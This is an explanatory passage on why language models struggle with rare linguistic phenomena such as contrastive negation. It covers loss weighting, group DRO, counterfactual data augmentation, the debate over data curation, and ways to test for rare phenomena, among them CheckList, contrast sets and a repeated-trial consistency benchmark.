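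A small share of the data can still contain many examples. By most estimates, children hear between 6 and 60 million words by age five. At nine words per sentence, 30 million words make about 3.3 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is more than 3,000 examples. Legate and Yang's 0.1% is an upper limit, but it is five times the share of utterances in the BabyLM corpus that contain a phrase like "a beautiful five days".

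Another reply is that children can learn from related sentences, as Misra and Mahowald's models did. Early attempts to show this with computers were unconvincing. Simple statistical models seemed to learn the question rule, but later work found they failed on other types of sentence. Neural networks trained to turn statements into questions also failed unless researchers built in some preference for grammatical structure.

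Yang and colleagues trained language models on 10 to 100 million words and tested them on questions and three other phenomena from the debate over whether children need innate grammatical knowledge. In the training sets of up to 50 million words, about three-quarters of the words were speech. Neural models scored above chance with as few as 10 million words, without any built-in grammar. This weakens the claim that only innate knowledge could explain how children learn these phenomena.

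Children still learned most of the phenomena from less language than the models did. Yang and colleagues tried building three kinds of preference into the models, two specific to language and one more general. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four phenomena. The comparison between children and models is rough because researchers test them in different ways.

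The contrast that Ettinger and colleagues drew has changed since 2017. Language models now handle many rare distinctions, but the most capable ones need far more text than any child hears. OLMo 3 was trained on six trillion tokens, about 200,000 times the 30 million words a child hears. Scivetti and colleagues (2026) suggest that models miss some meanings because they lack children's physical and social experience. Blind children also learn to speak, so sight, at least, cannot be essential for learning a language.

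### Where more text does not help

Language models cannot reliably learn exceptions from related constructions. English speakers cannot normally ask "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", because a question word cannot stand for something inside a clause like "after seeing Jack". But they can ask "Which report did you file without reading?" Yang and colleagues cite research in which language models learned such restrictions but not the known exceptions. A model that generalizes from the common pattern will tend to get the exceptions wrong, so it has to learn them from their own examples.

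The same is true of facts about individual words. A model can't infer from the grammar of other verbs that "flounce" rarely takes an object. It has to see the word often enough to learn this, and more training text helps only to the extent that it contains the word.

More text of the same kind also doesn't change the balance between competing patterns, such as "not" and the association between Spain and Madrid. "Let alone" has no such competitor in most sentences, because its meaning usually agrees with what a model has already learned about shrimp and squid or about large and small rocks. Some of the smaller models that Scivetti and colleagues tracked during training improved first on sentences where the construction and common sense agreed, and only much later on sentences where they conflicted, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one".

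Scale is also less useful outside English, the language of all these experiments. In a language with only 100 million words of training text, a phrase as rare as "let alone" would occur about 430 times. The BabyLM models saw about that many examples of "let alone" and learned its form but not its meaning.

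## Changing the loss or the data to favour rare phenomena

When more text of the same kind will not help, a developer can give existing examples of a phenomenon more weight in training or add new examples. Researchers have tried both with negation, and both have drawbacks in other areas.

### Weighting the loss

A weighted loss multiplies the loss on each example by a number that the researcher chooses:

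L_w(f) = (1/m) × [w₁ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + wₘℓ(yₘ, f(xₘ))]

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary empirical risk.

The weights can change which model wins. Take the earlier choice between a rule that misreads every contrastive negation (1% of sentences) and one that misreads 2% of all other sentences, and call them rule A and rule B. If a sentence with contrastive negation has weight w and any other sentence has weight 1, the weighted losses are:

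- Rule A: 0.01 × w
- Rule B: 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198

Rule A has the lower loss when w is 1, and rule B has the lower loss when w exceeds 1.98. Switching from A to B raises the error on ordinary text from 1% to 1.98%. Choosing w therefore means deciding how much worse it is to misread a contrastive negation than to misread something else.

Importance weighting avoids that decision when the developer knows how common the phenomenon will be when the model is used. The weight for each kind of example is its share of the examples in use divided by its share of the training examples. If 20% of the sentences in use will contain contrastive negation, those sentences get a weight of 20 and the others about 0.81. The weighted losses are 0.20 for rule A and 0.016 for rule B, which are the error rates the rules would have in use.

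### Why the weights can stop mattering

Loss weights affect the choice between rules A and B because both rules make mistakes. A large neural network can often fit every training example, which leaves no mistakes for the weights to make more or less important.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using 5,000 of each. They gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on a test image's label 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting values. (The first figure uses majority votes among nine networks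 per weighting, which makes agreement easier.)

The mathematics of cross-entropy loss explains why. Let s be the lead of an example's right answer, meaning the amount by which its score exceeds the wrong answer's. When s is large, the loss is about e^(−s), and a weight of w changes it to:

w × e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln w))

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as subtracting ln 256, or about 5.5, from the lead. This matters greatly when leads are around 5. But a network that already fits all its training examples can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, and once the leads are in the hundreds, subtracting 5.5 makes hardly any difference. The boundary between the labels then depends almost entirely on where the examples lie. Earlier researchers had proved a version of this for linear networks, and *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan,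 2021) formally analysed it for deep ones.

Early stopping preserves some of the weights' influence because it ends training while the leads are still small. L2 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, also preserves some by keeping the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not penalize large parameters, and it did not help in these experiments. Byrd and Lipton found it troubling that the effect of a weight depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. This dependence means that giving an example a weight of 20 may not have the same effect as including 20 copies of it.

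The problem is less serious for language models than the cat and dog experiment suggests. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. With extreme weights, the model's predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but researchers normally fine-tune BERT for only three or four. In pretraining, the next word is uncertain, so a model never fits its text perfectly and the weights should keep their influence.

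Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images of one of two animals, the network labeled more test images as the other animal, and weighting the loss did not correct this. They suggest discarding common examples instead of weighting if the dataset is large enough. For contrastive negation, though, discarding enough sentences to have equal numbers with and without it would remove 98% of the data.

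### Group-robust training

A fixed weight reflects how rare a group of examples is, but some rare groups are easy and some common ones are hard. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets the weights according to the loss instead. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, one for each group

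Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for this:

1. The researcher sorts the training examples into groups and gives each group the same weight.
2. The algorithm draws examples from the groups and computes the model's loss on them.
3. It multiplies each sampled group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
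4. It takes a gradient step in which each example counts in proportion to its group's weight, then returns to step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 2 and 0.1, and η is 0.1. If both groups contribute to every update, the harder group's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.55 after one update and would reach 0.87 after ten if the losses stayed the same. As the model improves on that group, the losses move closer together and the weights shift more slowly. The extra computation adds less than 5% to training time.

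Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on MultiNLI (another name for MNLI), where negation words in the hypothesis are a cue for contradiction. They made six groups by combining the three labels with the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), one of many later papers to use the same groups, lists their sizes in the training set:

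| Label | Without a negation word | With a negation word |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Of the hypotheses with a negation word, 76% are contradictions. The two small groups on the right, 1.7% of the data, go against this cue. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives an example from the neutral group, with the premise "that's not too bad" and the hypothesis "it's better than nothing".

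The next table shows BERT's accuracy on new examples. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on whichever of the six groups it found hardest.

| Training objective | Stopped early | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average loss | No | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | No | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Average loss | Yes | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, group DRO made almost no difference. BERT fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group under both objectives, so there was little training loss left to redistribute, but it still failed on new examples from the worst group. With early stopping, the model could not fit every training example, and group DRO improved accuracy on the rare groups while losing some on the common ones. Stronger L2 regularization helped on two sets of photographs but did not help BERT.

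Fixed weights did not work here, even with early stopping. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled all six groups equally often, examples from the smallest group appeared about 23 times as often as under random sampling. BERT's worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% when it was trained on the average loss and tuned the same way. They suspect that the rare group received too much emphasis at the expense of the others. They also constructed a small example in which no fixed weights lead to the solution with the lowest worst-case loss.

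Whether group DRO's gain of 11.7 points on the worst group justifies a loss of 1.4 points overall depends on how much the rare cases matter. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up about ten of a random thousand pairs. Out of that thousand, group DRO would get roughly one more of these ten right but about 14 fewer pairs right overall. The trade-off makes sense for someone who expects negation words to lose their link with contradiction, but not for someone who expects more data of the same kind.

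The experiment also provides limited evidence about negation, since its groups do not involve the word "not". It tests whether a model has stopped treating "never" as a sign of contradiction. A model could pass by ignoring "never" altogether, at least in cases where the word doesn't affect the answer.

### Successors for language models

Much stronger models have replaced BERT, so the accuracies above are now mainly of historical interest. Recent work applies the same idea to training large language models, usually with groups unrelated to grammar. *RobustDebias* (2026), for example, uses groups such as sentences with gendered language or religious terms to reduce social bias.

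*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts group DRO to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The algorithm groups problems by difficulty, measured by how often the model has recently solved each one, and moves problems between groups as the model improves. A group's weight grows exponentially with its average loss. Using the average rather than the total keeps a large group of easy problems from outweighing a small group of hard ones.

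They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Compared with standard training, the method raised the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. In a smaller test, it raised accuracy on the worst group of problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. The method doesn't require anyone to name the groups in advance, but it does require a way to tell whether each answer is right. A rare construction could also occur at every level of difficulty without standing out at any of them.

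In pretraining, a high loss is a poor guide to what a model has neglected. Some text, such as a list of names, is hard to predict however well the model has learned the language. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) uses a rule that works in the opposite direction to group DRO, with each source of text weighted in proportion to:

1 / √(average loss on that source)

One rule gives more weight to sources with lower loss, so a source with a loss of 0.5 gets twice the weight of one with a loss of 2.0. In a test on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, each mathematics token counted about two to three times as much as a general-knowledge token. This worked about as well as a fixed ratio of two to one, which the researchers had found by trying several. Mathematics was the rarer source, but it got more weight because its loss was lower.

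Other methods weight individual tokens. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) bases the weights on TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one document but occur in few others. "Not" therefore gets one of the lowest weights of any word. This may do little harm, since a model learns what "not" does mainly by predicting the words after it. But those words are weighted by how rare they are, regardless of whether a negation determines them, so the method doesn't single out the cases where negation affects the prediction.

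*Stop Jostling* (2026) addresses a side effect of cross-entropy on rare tokens. At every step, the loss adjusts the internal vectors of all tokens, both correct and incorrect. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all the changes to its vector come from unrelated text. The method limits which incorrect tokens each step affects, and is mainly intended to help languages with little training text.

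### Adding examples of negation

Giving rare examples more weight in the loss cannot add examples that the data lack. For negation, the simplest way to add them is to negate existing sentences by rule. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a program that inserts "not" after a verb such as "is" or "have" and changes the label where necessary. For example, a premise that entails "A dog is playing in the park" contradicts "A dog is not playing in the park", so the label changes from entailment to contradiction.

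Negating hypotheses with a program takes almost no effort but can make things worse. Negating only entailed hypotheses would produce thousands of new contradictions that contain "not", reinforcing the shortcut models already use of treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. The program therefore also has to negate contradicted hypotheses, many of which then become entailed. Even so, the new sentences all contain the same simple kind of negation, and a model may learn to handle only that kind. When McCoy and colleagues added template-generated sentences to MNLI, BERT learned a new shortcut about passives from them.

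A counterfactual edit changes an example just enough to change its label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, had a language model write such edits for SNLI. In SNLI's training data, "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. The model rewrote the premises and left the hypotheses unchanged. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a premise about a boy in a pool, but a new premise about an empty pool would make it true. After such edits, "nobody is" no longer predicts the label. Two language models, including the one that wrote the edits, checked each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted.

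The edits covered the 20 two-word phrases most closely tied to a label, including some without negation, such as "is sleeping". This produced 14,631 new pairs alongside the same number of originals. Román Jaimes then took an ELECTRA-Small model already fine-tuned on SNLI and trained it further, either on these pairs alone or on an equal mixture of them and random SNLI pairs, with a new random selection for each pass. Consistency is the share of cases in which the model gets both the original and its edited version right.

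| Further training | Accuracy on SNLI | Consistency on edited examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edited pairs and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Any model that stops using shortcuts should lose some accuracy on SNLI, because the shortcuts give right answers there. But mixing in ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy without lowering consistency, so most of the drop must have come from forgetting, in which training on a narrow set of examples damages what a model learned before.

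The gain in consistency is harder to interpret. The test had only 468 originals with their edits, made by the same procedure and from many of the same phrases as the training data. A model that had learned patterns in how the language model wrote the edits would therefore also do well. Training on the edits also teaches a model not to rely on "nobody", which is different from teaching it what the word means, though a model that gets both versions right must at least be using the premise.

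Two other studies trained models on negation more directly. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) continued the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks that involve negation and need no human labels. Both models improved on nine negation tests. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned models on sentences with negation and sentences with hedges such as "may". Using both kinds worked best, and the negation data contributed more. This paper calls some forgetting inevitable in any further training, but the amount varies. Yoon and colleagues' confidence-adaptive training, for instance, hardly lowered Gemma's scores on general tests.

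### The dispute over curation

Adding or removing text to teach a model something is a form of curation, and NLP researchers disagree about whether to do it. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues criticized training ever larger language models on web text that nobody had examined. Yoav Goldberg replied that there are good uses for a model that reflects "how the language is actually being used" rather than how someone thinks people should use it. Rogers (2021) collected the arguments on both sides in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* and favored curation.

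The technical side of Goldberg's point is that curation distorts how often a construction appears, and that frequency is part of what there is to know about a language. This matters particularly for rare phenomena. A classifier trained on extra reviews with contrastive negation can still learn the right label for every review. A language model, however, learns how often words follow one another, so if half its training sentences contained contrastive negation, it would learn that English speakers use the construction in about half their sentences.

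Rogers accepts that a researcher who wants to study language as it is should not alter a representative sample, but denies that the usual training data are such a sample. GPT-2, for example, was trained on web pages linked to by Reddit users, who are not typical of the population. On this view, whoever trains a model already decides whose language and which subjects to include, if only by taking what was easy to collect, and can choose only how much thought to give that decision. Rogers adds that most NLP systems are built for a task, which the natural distribution may not suit. Most everyday questions are about things like the time and the weather, so a question-answering system trained on a faithful sample of them would not be much use.

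An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper argued that the datasets are now so large that they are no longer samples. Rogers answers that they still leave out most speech, and that people without internet access or on closed platforms contribute little. Enlarging a dataset also does not raise the proportion of rare phenomena in it. Rogers cites a study in which RoBERTa learned irregular English verbs from under 10 million tokens but still struggled with island effects (restrictions on where a question word can come from) after 30 billion.

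Opponents of curation can also argue that better algorithms would make it unnecessary. Deep learning became popular because researchers no longer had to define everything in advance, and curation would again require them to define each phenomenon and find hundreds of examples of it. Rogers considers it an open question which approach will work better, but points out that testing an algorithm on a rare phenomenon takes much of the same work. Someone still has to identify the phenomenon, build a test for it and check that the test does not overlap with the training data.

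Later evidence partly supports both sides. Language models learned the meaning of "let alone" from ordinary text, without anyone selecting examples of it, which favors relying on scale. But the same kind of training has left models unreliable on simple negated questions, and a little targeted training helped. Developers already choose what their data contain, whether or not they should. One mixture, for example, has seven parts knowledge to one part mathematics.

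### Who makes the list

Weights, groups and added examples can favor a phenomenon only after someone has specified it, and the theoretical guarantees for every group have the same limit. An inexact specification can still help. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the rare group. They gave the algorithm a label for whether the person was wearing lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes, instead of the person's gender. Accuracy on the worst of the groups defined by hair color and gender was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm was given gender and 37.8% when the model was trained on the average loss.

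Language models can now help identify the cues that classifiers rely on. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the cue. The system keeps the cues that predict a label and that a classifier demonstrably uses. On MNLI, it found word overlap and negation words without hints from the researchers. It can then run each program on the training data to find examples whose label differs from the one the cue predicts. These examples may be very rare even when the cue is common.

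Ravuru and Srivastava used these cues to retrain BERT. Their best method for natural language inference gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label, and combined BERT with a small model that saw only the cues, so that BERT gained less from examples the cues could solve. Accuracy rose by 12.6 points to 65.0% on HANS, fell by at most 1.2 points on MNLI, and hardly changed on SNLI. For classifying toxic comments, where the rare groups involve mentions of particular identities, the system's cues covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight identities that people had listed. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had achieved with groups labeled by hand.

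The system cannot find cues, such as topic or style, that no short program can detect. It also looks for cues that predict a label, and many rare constructions predict nothing. For example, the system would miss contrastive negation if it were equally common under every label, even if it were rare and hard.

Another approach gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong, without naming the phenomena involved. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, BERT trained this way on MNLI scored 75.4% on SNLI, compared with 80.1% after ordinary training. This approach can also give extra weight to mislabeled examples. Suppose a model fails on the 0.4% of QNLI examples where negation changes the label, and 1% of the labels are wrong. If it predicts the true label for everything else, about 70% of the examples that receive extra weight will be mislabeled.

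A complete list would not solve the problem either, because weights are relative. A researcher can give contrastive negation half the total weight, but if a hundred phenomena that never occur together must count equally, each gets at most 1%, which is the share contrastive negation already has in ordinary writing.

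## Testing and error analysis for rare phenomena

In training, giving one phenomenon more weight leaves less for the others. Testing doesn't require this trade-off, because researchers can test each phenomenon separately and report a score for each. However, they usually test on a random sample, in which a rare phenomenon hardly appears.

### What a random development set misses

For their 2017 contest, Ettinger and colleagues collected a development set of 500 sentences from film reviews. If a phenomenon occurs in a share p of sentences, the chance that n random sentences contain no example of it is (1 − p)^n. For a phenomenon that occurs in 0.2% of sentences:

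(1 − 0.002)^500 = 0.37

More than a third of such development sets would have no example, and the average would be one. If a classifier mislabels 5% of the sentences, the researcher has 25 mistakes to read. Usually no more than one will involve the phenomenon, so the researcher can easily take it for an accident.

With about 1,500 sentences, the chance of finding at least one example rises to 95%, but one example is not enough to estimate an error rate. Collecting 50 examples takes about 25,000 random sentences. Suppose the classifier gets 40 of the 50 right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard 95% interval:

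accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

This gives 80%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples, or about 100,000 random sentences.

The formula also understates the uncertainty of small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even for a test of three questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem. The Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89% for 40 right answers out of 50, and from 70% to 100% for nine out of nine.

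*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a planned test of machine translation for two African languages, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, has about nine items per phenomenon. Because these samples are so small, its designers intend to publish the score for each phenomenon with an interval and a warning, and to base their main claims on all 180 test items together. Hossain and colleagues' test of RoBERTa on about 20 QNLI examples also used too small a sample to give a precise score. If a model got 13 of 20 right, the Wilson interval would run from 43% to 82%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

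Progress on a rare phenomenon is just as hard to see in an average. If a phenomenon occurs in 0.2% of sentences and a new version of a classifier cuts the error on it from 50% to zero, overall accuracy rises by 0.1 points, perhaps from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand test examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, according to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). Few NLP test sets are that large, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that many NLP experiments are too small for the effects they are meant to detect.

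An average score can also hide differences between models. When Algayres and colleagues compared small language models, the models' scores differed much more on rare words than on common ones.

### Build It Break It

The 2017 contest, Build It Break It, replaced the random test set with one that people wrote in order to make the systems fail. "Builders" first made systems for labeling film reviews as positive or negative. "Breakers" then saw the systems' answers on the 500 development sentences and wrote minimal pairs, each consisting of a sentence from a real review and an altered version of it. Finally, the builders ran their systems on all the pairs. (A parallel contest, on answering questions about who did what in a sentence, attracted no outside builders.)

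A pair broke a system if the system labeled one of the two sentences correctly and the other incorrectly. If the change was small enough, the organizers could then say what had caused the failure. They scored each team of breakers as follows:

score = average over all systems of (system's accuracy on the development set × share of the team's pairs that broke it)

The accuracy term gives teams more credit for breaking more accurate systems. If 30% of a team's pairs break a system with 80% accuracy, that system contributes 24% to the average.

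The organizers ran six systems, including three they had added themselves. The systems' average F1 scores on the breakers' sentences ranged from 0.46 to 0.53, and between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each system. The teams from Utrecht University and Ohio State University, which made varied linguistic changes, scored 31.2 and 28.7. Two teams that generated most of their changes by machine scored 19.3 and 7.5. All six systems predate BERT, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

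The share of sentence pairs that break a system is not a good measure of its quality, because a system that gets both sentences wrong counts as unbroken. In one pair, the breakers changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain", but the review was still positive. The change broke two systems that relied on short sequences of words, but not a third, which wrongly labeled both versions negative.

Another pair broke all six systems. The original review calls a film a bizarre and sometimes repulsive exercise that is "a little too willing" to enjoy its own weirdness. The breakers changed this to "just willing enough" and labeled the new version positive, but every system labeled both versions negative. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems could not recognize the positive effect of "just willing enough". Yet the altered review still calls the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive, and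 a reader could reasonably take it as negative, in which case all six systems labeled it correctly.

The organizers found some of the breakers' labels questionable and proposed having outsiders check any label that a participant disputed. They also complained that some pairs differed too much to reveal the cause of a failure, and they wanted several pairs for each phenomenon before drawing firm conclusions. They suggested anonymous entries because builders may have been reluctant to submit systems for others to break. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) later addressed the problem of doubtful labels by checking the labels of inference examples that people had written to fool a model.

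### CheckList and simple negation

A contest depends on what its participants happen to try. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a more systematic method, CheckList, which they based on software testing. The tester draws up a grid with one row for each capability, such as negation or word order, and fills it with three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality:** simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor."
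- **Invariance:** a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline.
- **Directional expectation:** a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so a tester can run them on any natural text. For minimum functionality tests, the tester can use a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" to generate many sentences from short lists of words.

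Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services and two research models trained on SST-2. The table shows each system's failure rate on four of the negation tests.

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | Neutral | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
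| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

These results date from 2019 and 2020 and don't measure current systems, but they show how much an ordinary test can miss. On the SST-2 validation sentences that contain negation, BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9%, barely below their scores on the whole set. One explanation is that a model can often ignore negation in real reviews, as Hossain and colleagues found for 63% of the SST-2 examples that contain it. The template sentences have few cues other than the negation.

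The table is weaker evidence against RoBERTa than it appears. BERT and RoBERTa did poorly on neutral sentences because they had been trained only on positive and negative reviews. On two of the other three tests, RoBERTa failed less than 8% of the time.

Sentences from one template are not independent evidence, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on the rest. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. A 100% failure rate on a negation template is therefore strong evidence about that template, but weaker evidence about negation in general.

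CheckList also helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed. The team behind Microsoft's service already had its own tests for negation, but in a session of about five hours it found many bugs it had not known about. In a second study, 18 people with NLP experience spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 5.5 for those who had a list of capabilities and 6.2 for those who also had templates. With six people in each group, these averages are rough, but most of the gain came from the list alone.

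### Contrast sets

Template sentences are simpler than most real text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from real test examples. Experts edit each example slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set if it gets every version right. The experts edit without looking at a model's answers, so the sets do not target one model's weaknesses.

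They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows three of them.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Grammatical attachment of phrases | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The third task is to decide what a phrase describes. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. Judging by the scores, the parser got exactly one of the two versions right in about three-quarters of such pairs, so it was mostly choosing the same attachment whatever came after "with". An average over ordinary text would probably not reveal this, because any particular combination such as "demanded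 talks with" is rare.

To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers answered examples written by others in their group. On film reviews, their accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, while BERT's fell by almost ten points. Human accuracy fell by up to seven points on the three other tasks they checked, so difficulty may explain part of the models' drop on those tasks.

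Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 takes 17 to 50 hours. Researchers can also record which phenomenon each edit involves and report a score for each phenomenon. As with ordinary test sets, failing a contrast set shows that a model has a weakness, but passing does not prove that it has none, since nobody can write every possible edit.

### Linzen's case and a defense of random test sets

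In 2020, Linzen argued against relying only on test data from the same distribution as the training data. A random split puts the same accidental patterns in the training and test sets, so a model that has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction scores well on the test.

Linzen called for "normative evaluation", in which experts write controlled examples that describe how a system ought to behave. Unlike adversarial examples, these are not designed to fool a particular system. Researchers should not fine-tune models on them, because they may contain accidental patterns of their own. Linzen also wanted every benchmark to report accuracy for each phenomenon, and suggested alternative overall scores that would reward a large gain on one phenomenon even if accuracy on others fell slightly. GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, already included expert-written diagnostic examples,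 but researchers paid much more attention to its overall score.

Bowman and Dahl agreed that the existing benchmarks were poor, but wanted to replace them with better iid benchmarks. Experts tend to write examples of phenomena that linguists already study, so a test made only of such examples could steer the field towards those phenomena and away from others that matter for the task. Bowman and Dahl objected even more to adversarial filtering, in which researchers keep only the examples that a particular model gets wrong. This removes phenomena that the model already handles, and a new model can do better merely by making different mistakes.

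Bowman and Dahl accept expert-written test sets for diagnosing specific failures, and Linzen sees some value in overall scores, so the two positions are closer than they look. A random sample is the right way to estimate how often a system will fail on similar data, but a poor way to find out how the system handles a phenomenon that occurs once in 500 sentences.

### Humanity's First Exam

Current models get most simple questions right, so a single answer to each question reveals few of their weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether 18 recent models could answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. More than half of the questions include an image.

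Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers to each question in a family, drawn at random from the six, would all be right. With c right answers out of six, the chance for one question is:

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

A family's score is the product of the results for its four questions. If a model gets one of its 24 answers for a family wrong, one result is 5/15 and the other three are 1, so the family's score is 33%.

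| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some drop is inevitable with such a strict measure. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions.

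For the 12 best models, most question families with any mistakes had them on only one of their four questions. Different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, and the other three caused few mistakes. A researcher who tests a phenomenon with a single sentence could therefore easily choose one that the model handles correctly and miss the failure.

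Most of this unreliability has little to do with language, since misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. On families without images, the nine highest-ranked models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. In 8% of the errors, a model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, such as a new condition in a well-known riddle. These errors are the most like neglect of a rare phenomenon.

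How easy the questions are also depends on who is answering. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on the whole test. Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether people answer consistently across repeated tries and variants, so we don't know how the 86% compares with human reliability.

### Missing ability or unfamiliar format

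A model may fail a challenge set because it cannot handle the phenomenon, or because its training data contained nothing similar. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They trained a model a little further on a few examples from the challenge set, then tested it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. There are three main outcomes:

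- The model now does well on both, which suggests that its original training data had a gap.
- Neither score changes much, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
- The model gets worse on the original test, which suggests that the two datasets conflict in some way.

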